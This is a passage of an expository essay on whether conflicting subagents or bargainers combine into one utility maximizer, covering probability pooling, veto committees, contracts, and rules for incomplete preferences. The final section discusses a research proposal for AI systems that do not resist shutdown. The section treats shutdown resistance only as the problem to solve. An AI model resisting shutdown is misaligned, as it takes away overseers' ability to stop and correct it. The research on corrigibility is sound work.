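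Critics of Ngo's argument reply that ideal bargainers would still form a single utility maximizer. Such bargainers would never accept a deal if another was better for both. If they also share the same beliefs, any deal they accept maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. At most, they might need a coin toss to choose the weights.

The cake example also looks less troubling if we take the members' preferences literally. Suppose cake prices vary, so that each day the pair's budget buys either three cakes for one member or two for the other, and each member is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If they split the budget evenly, each gets 1.25 cakes a day on average. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper to supply that day, each averages 1.5. People who value every cake equally should prefer the second arrangement, which is also what an agent that weights them equally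 would choose.

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can also split a single cake between two people if each values extra cake less the more they have. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give each of them half, and weights of 2 to 1 give them 80% and 20%.

Ngo accepted these points about ideal bargainers but thought the arrangement would fail under slightly more realistic conditions. Each member has a reason to misstate what their cakes cost. A member who discovers that their cakes will always be the expensive ones has a reason to leave. And a friend of Ana's could offer the pair cheap pies on the condition that Ana eats them, so that the pair would spend on her money that would have gone to Ben. So whether the members should create a utility maximizer or a procedure depends on how well they can check each other's claims and enforce the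 deal.

### Pooling the members' probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when every member gains by joining a group. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution describes both what the agent tends to bring about and what it wants, and the agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They have language models in mind, which produce text by drawing each word from such a distribution.

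They compare two ways to combine members' distributions *P*ᵢ, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i\beta_iP_i(o),\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_iP_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The *linear pool* is an average, and has the same effect as choosing a member at random to decide. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities instead, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and converting it back into probabilities. A member gains from joining if

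$$\sum_o\big(P(o)-P_i(o)\big)\log P_i(o)>0$$

which means that, on balance, the pool moves probability towards outcomes that the member already favours.

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weight and both usually eat Italian food. When they don't, Ana nearly always has Thai and Ben nearly always has Indian.

| | Italian | Thai | Indian | Average utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
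| Ben alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| Linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |

Both gain under the logarithmic pool. Thai food is very unlikely for one of them and Indian food for the other, so multiplying their probabilities makes both foods unlikely. Italian food then becomes more likely than it was for either Ana or Ben alone. Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which everyone gains exist for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight and there are enough outcomes, which for two members means at least three.

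With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool's probability always lies between the two members' probabilities, so pooling can't strengthen a preference they share. If Ana eats Italian food 80% of the time and Ben 60%, the pooled probability is about 71%, and Ben gains while Ana loses. If Ben eats it only 40% of the time, the pooled probability is about 62% and both lose.

With any number of outcomes, the linear pool never makes one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than the members' distributions are on average, but a member gains only when the pool concentrates on what that member favours. The weighted total of the gains is therefore always negative. The logarithmic pool also has limits, because some members are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever the weights.

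These gains depend on what the members would do alone. If Ana could choose Italian food every night, her utility would be log 0.8, or about −0.22, which is higher than her utility under either pool. She gains by joining Ben only on the assumption that she would otherwise keep drawing her dinners at random. This assumption fits a language model better than it fits a person who can pick her favourite option.

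Lee and colleagues prove that an agent made up of subagents can gain by joining a group even when one of those subagents loses. For example, a woman may benefit from joining a productive team even though it frustrates the part of her that wants to sleep.

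## Do conflicting subagents have reason to bind themselves into one agent?

Part of the woman on the productive team wants to work late and part of her wants to sleep. If neither part can overrule the other, she may have no overall preference between the two. Her preferences are *incomplete* if she neither ranks a pair of outcomes nor finds them exactly equal in value. An extra $5 for working late would decide the matter if the two options were exactly equal for her, but she may still be undecided if she cannot compare them.

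No utility function fits such preferences, and many decision theorists argue that people whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes waste resources. If they are right, her subagents have a reason to reach some agreement.

### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) proposed treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents that must all agree to any change. Each of these subagents has its own utility function, whereas the theory of Cartesian frames defines subagents by their options.

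One of Wentworth's committees has two members and is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But if they are offered a swap between a mushroom pizza and a pepperoni pizza, they keep whichever they have, because the member who would lose a topping vetoes the swap.

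Nobody can drain this committee's money through a cycle of trades, because every trade it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Wentworth shows that any preferences over finitely many outcomes can be represented as those of such a committee, as long as they contain no cycles. We give each outcome a position on several scales, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on all of them. Each scale is one member's utility. The smallest number of scales needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas and one for any complete ranking.

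Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Traders rarely miss easy profits, but which goods the market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they will never agree to redistribute it. Wentworth concluded that a committee is often a better model than a single utility maximizer, both for markets and for people with competing desires.

### The pizza contract

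Four years later Wentworth abandoned part of this view, and credited Nate Soares with the argument against it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, contend that a committee with vetoes misses gains that its members could secure by signing a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
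| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. A utility function for the pair would have to give anchovy the same utility as mushroom and the same utility as pepperoni, which is impossible if pepperoni has a higher utility than mushroom.

Suppose half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy for it, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second. Before any offer arrives, they could sign a contract in which both give up their vetoes.

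| | They end up with | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both waive their vetoes | anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

They get anchovy half the time in either case. The contract only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain.

The agreement has to bind them, however. If they turn out to have the mushroom pizza, John loses 1 by accepting anchovy and gains nothing, so he would like to back out. He is in the same position as someone whom the mugger asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails, because the policy was worthwhile only for a case that did not arise. An updateless John would accept the anchovy anyway, but a John who decides afresh will veto it unless something stops him. David knows this, so he has no reason to sign an agreement that doesn't bind John.

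The simple contract also fails if one kind of offer is much more common. Suppose John and David start with mushroom only one time in four. With vetoes, John expects 1.25 and David 2.5. If both waive their vetoes, John expects 2.5 but David expects only 2.25, because he now gives up anchovy three times in four.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John waives his veto for certain, and David waives his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign. The chance of getting anchovy is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4, the same as before the contract. Pepperoni again replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter of cases. John now expects 1.5 and David 2.75, so each gains 0.25.

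Because this contract doesn't change the chance of anchovy, John and David can see that it helps them both without knowing how strongly either feels. If they do know, they can bargain over David's probability, since both gain whenever it is between 1/6 and 2/3, and John wants it as high as possible. They face the same choice when they pick weights for the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Any weight for John between 1/3 and 2/3, with the rest for David, ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last, as the full contract does.

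### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers some outcome B to another, A, and cannot rank a third, C, against either. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They argue that an agent with such preferences can always improve on them:

1. Give the agent a new preference for C over A with probability *p*, and a new preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes C more common, and raising *q* makes it rarer.
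2. Start with both probabilities at 1. If C is now more common than it was originally, lower *p* until the original frequency returns. If C is rarer, lower *q* instead.
3. C is then as common as ever, but the agent sometimes gets B where it used to get A.

If no such trio exists, the preferences already fit a utility function. Suppose the agent cannot rank outcomes X and Y against each other, but prefers X to Z. It must rank Y against Z, because otherwise the three would form a forbidden trio. It cannot prefer Z to Y, since it would then prefer X to Y as well. So it prefers Y to Z. Outcomes that the agent cannot rank against each other therefore compare the same way with every other outcome, and we can give them the same utility.

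Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to precommit to more complete ones, and subagents with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts until they act as a single utility maximizer.

This does not show that the subagents will maximize expected utility, which also requires a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the independence axiom. When a reader asked about this axiom, Wentworth had not looked into it much and did not know the answer. Giving unranked outcomes the same number can also misdescribe the agent. Another reader imagined two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. Neither will give up the seat, so as a committee they cannot rank the two possible rescues. There is no trio here, so they have no contract to sign. The method records the pair as indifferent about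 who is left to die, whereas the reader expected them to fight.

### When the members would not sign

The committee members are short-sighted when they trade, considering only the pizza on offer, but they think about all future trades when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is strange, but say it describes some real situations, in which a designer or evolution shapes the preferences of an agent that will not itself look ahead.

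If the members also look ahead when they trade, the value of a pizza depends on what they can exchange it for. For example, if many vegetarians would swap sausage for mushroom, John and David might want a mushroom pizza that neither intends to eat. They would want it less as the time for trading ran out, or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. No fixed ranking of toppings would suit every moment, so the contract would have to specify a policy for responding to such changes.

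Different beliefs can rule out a contract. Suppose John thinks there is a 90% chance that they will start with mushroom, while David thinks it is 50%. If John waives his veto with probability *j* and David with probability *d*, John expects to lose 0.9*j* and gain 0.2*d*, so he signs only if *d* is more than 4.5 times *j*. David expects to gain *j* and lose 0.5*d*, so he signs only if *d* is less than twice *j*, and no waivers satisfy both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the members might rescue the deal by adding a bet on the point they disagree about, much as the owners of Critch's cake-cutting robot did.

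Drawing up a contract also takes effort. In the case where they start with mushroom one time in four, no contract can give each member more than 0.25, so effort that takes 0.25 from each member is enough to leave the vetoes in place. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* added that members may fail to agree even when contracts take no effort, citing a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem implies that bargainers who know privately what a deal is worth to them will sometimes miss deals that would benefit both. Members may also dislike haggling or leaving things to chance.

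Wentworth and Lorell see a business opportunity in these gains, since an outsider could arrange the contract for a group whose vetoes are wasting something and take a fee. One reader pictured an entrepreneur visiting neighbours who keep blocking each other's building projects and offering each a contract to waive their objections with carefully chosen probabilities. Most economists think real markets do not act like a single utility maximizer. So either such entrepreneurs could still make a good deal of money, or the obstacles are serious, and we can't tell which from the pizza example.

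### Thornley's objection

In a comment on the argument, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. The committee refuses any trade that a member dislikes, regardless of what might follow. Thornley proposed another rule, *Caprice*, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under Caprice, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. It may choose any remaining sequence.

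We can apply the same idea to whole policies in the original pizza example, where the two kinds of offer are equally likely.

| Policy | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both offers | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only the anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only the pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Caprice excludes only the first policy, because accepting both offers is better on both counts. The agent can follow any other policy without having to decide how anchovy compares with the other toppings.

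An agent that follows Caprice doesn't need a complete ranking, but it does have to choose its policy in advance and keep to it. If it waits for an offer and then tosses a coin, its expected utilities are 1.75 and 2.25, and accepting both offers would again have been better on both counts.

Wentworth replied that an agent often cannot know which trades it will be offered. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Small decision trees hide this difficulty because they leave out nearly everything that might happen.

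Thornley answered that the agent needs only probabilities. Suppose that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy with probability *r*, and that the agent would accept. Taking the anchovy is then worth 1 + 2*r* by John's utilities and 3 − *r* by David's, while keeping the mushroom is worth 2 and 1 respectively. If *r* is above one half, taking the anchovy is better by both sets of utilities, so the agent takes it. If *r* is lower, the agent may do either without making a mistake by its own standards.

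An agent that has no idea later offers are coming may miss out on the pepperoni. But Thornley points out that it will not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Only someone with more foresight, such as a designer, could see a reason to complete those preferences for it.

Even a designer may gain nothing by fixing an agent's choices in advance. Suppose a short-sighted agent will choose between mushroom and anchovy. Half the time, choosing anchovy would have led to an offer of pepperoni, and half the time, choosing mushroom would have led to an offer of a better anchovy pizza. If the agent chooses mushroom with probability *p*, the chance that it misses a pizza it prefers to the one it gets is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. If the two situations instead have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, a designer can reduce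 the chance to 0.4 by making the agent always choose anchovy. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use Caprice.

### A rule that remembers

Petersen (2023) turned this objection into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The theorems build on a rule that Richard Bradley proposed for a single choice. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require complete preferences. His rule, *Strong Maximality*, first discards every option to which the agent prefers another, then every option exactly as good as one already discarded. The agent may pick any option that is left.

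Bradley's rule is not enough when choices come one after another. Abraham, who cannot rank obeying God against saving his son, could still set out for the mountain and then turn back, which would leave him worse off than refusing at home. Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* adds the requirement that, among the plans acceptable now, the agent must avoid any that was worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. Under this rule, Abraham either refuses at home or goes through with the sacrifice.

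Petersen proves that such an agent never has to accept a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain that it can foresee. This holds under uncertainty and for each of the three main ways of planning. For a resolute agent, the result is true almost by definition, since the agent keeps to an acceptable plan. A sophisticated agent can fail with Bradley's rule but succeeds with Petersen's. A naive agent also succeeds with Petersen's rule, provided that the probabilities of events do not depend on what it plans to do after them. That condition excludes some problems with predictors, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

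These theorems refute the claim that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid waste, but the rule has an uncomfortable consequence. Once Abraham has set out, it requires him to sacrifice his son, though he does not prefer this to turning back. His only reason to go on is an option he no longer has. Someone who doubts that an old plan can give an agent a reason to act now will have the same doubt about a lost option.

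### Does the agent complete its preferences anyway?

An agent that keeps avoiding options it once passed over might gradually come to act as if it could rank all its options. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it does not happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily and walk towards it. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

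Surprises can produce some trammelling. Suppose an agent turns down pepperoni for anchovy and is then unexpectedly offered mushroom. It cannot rank anchovy against mushroom, but it has to keep the anchovy because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it turned down. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. Suppose someone can rank all beach holidays against each other, and all mountain holidays, but never one kind against the other. Her choice between the best beach holiday and the best mountain holiday stays open however many surprises she meets.

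Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, because once it has arbitrarily chosen a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a ranking, because the agent might choose differently from the same menu next time. Varying choices also don't show that the agent finds anchovy and pepperoni exactly equal. If it did, it would always choose a slightly better anchovy pizza over pepperoni, and an agent with incomplete preferences need not.

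Another reader pressed the point with an agent that has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. If the agent foresees both trades, it will reliably give up mushroom for anchovy, even though it does not prefer anchovy to mushroom, because refusing would mean passing up a sure gain. Petersen agreed that the agent must make the first trade, but pointed out that it may then either keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni, so the preferential gap between those two remains.

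Wentworth and Petersen also disagreed about whether a deal between subagents shows that a single agent has reason to precommit. Wentworth expected that whenever subagents would strike a deal, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would precommit to act in the same way, but he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, rather than its imagined subagents, would strictly prefer to following the rule, and the exchange produced none. John gains from the contract because without it he gets the result of two vetoes, so an agent that already avoids that result has nothing to gain from a contract.

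The dispute matters to a proposal for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026), Thornley proposes giving these systems no preference between being shut down sooner and later. The paper's defence against money pumps is resolute choice, which lets the past affect an agent's preferences. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

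An agent that can live with incomplete preferences may still have no reason to keep them. Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent between its original preferences and some complete version of them. Thornley agreed in 2023 that this problem was unsolved. An agent that follows Caprice has no reason to sign a contract that completes its preferences, but it also has no reason to refuse if someone else offers to complete them.
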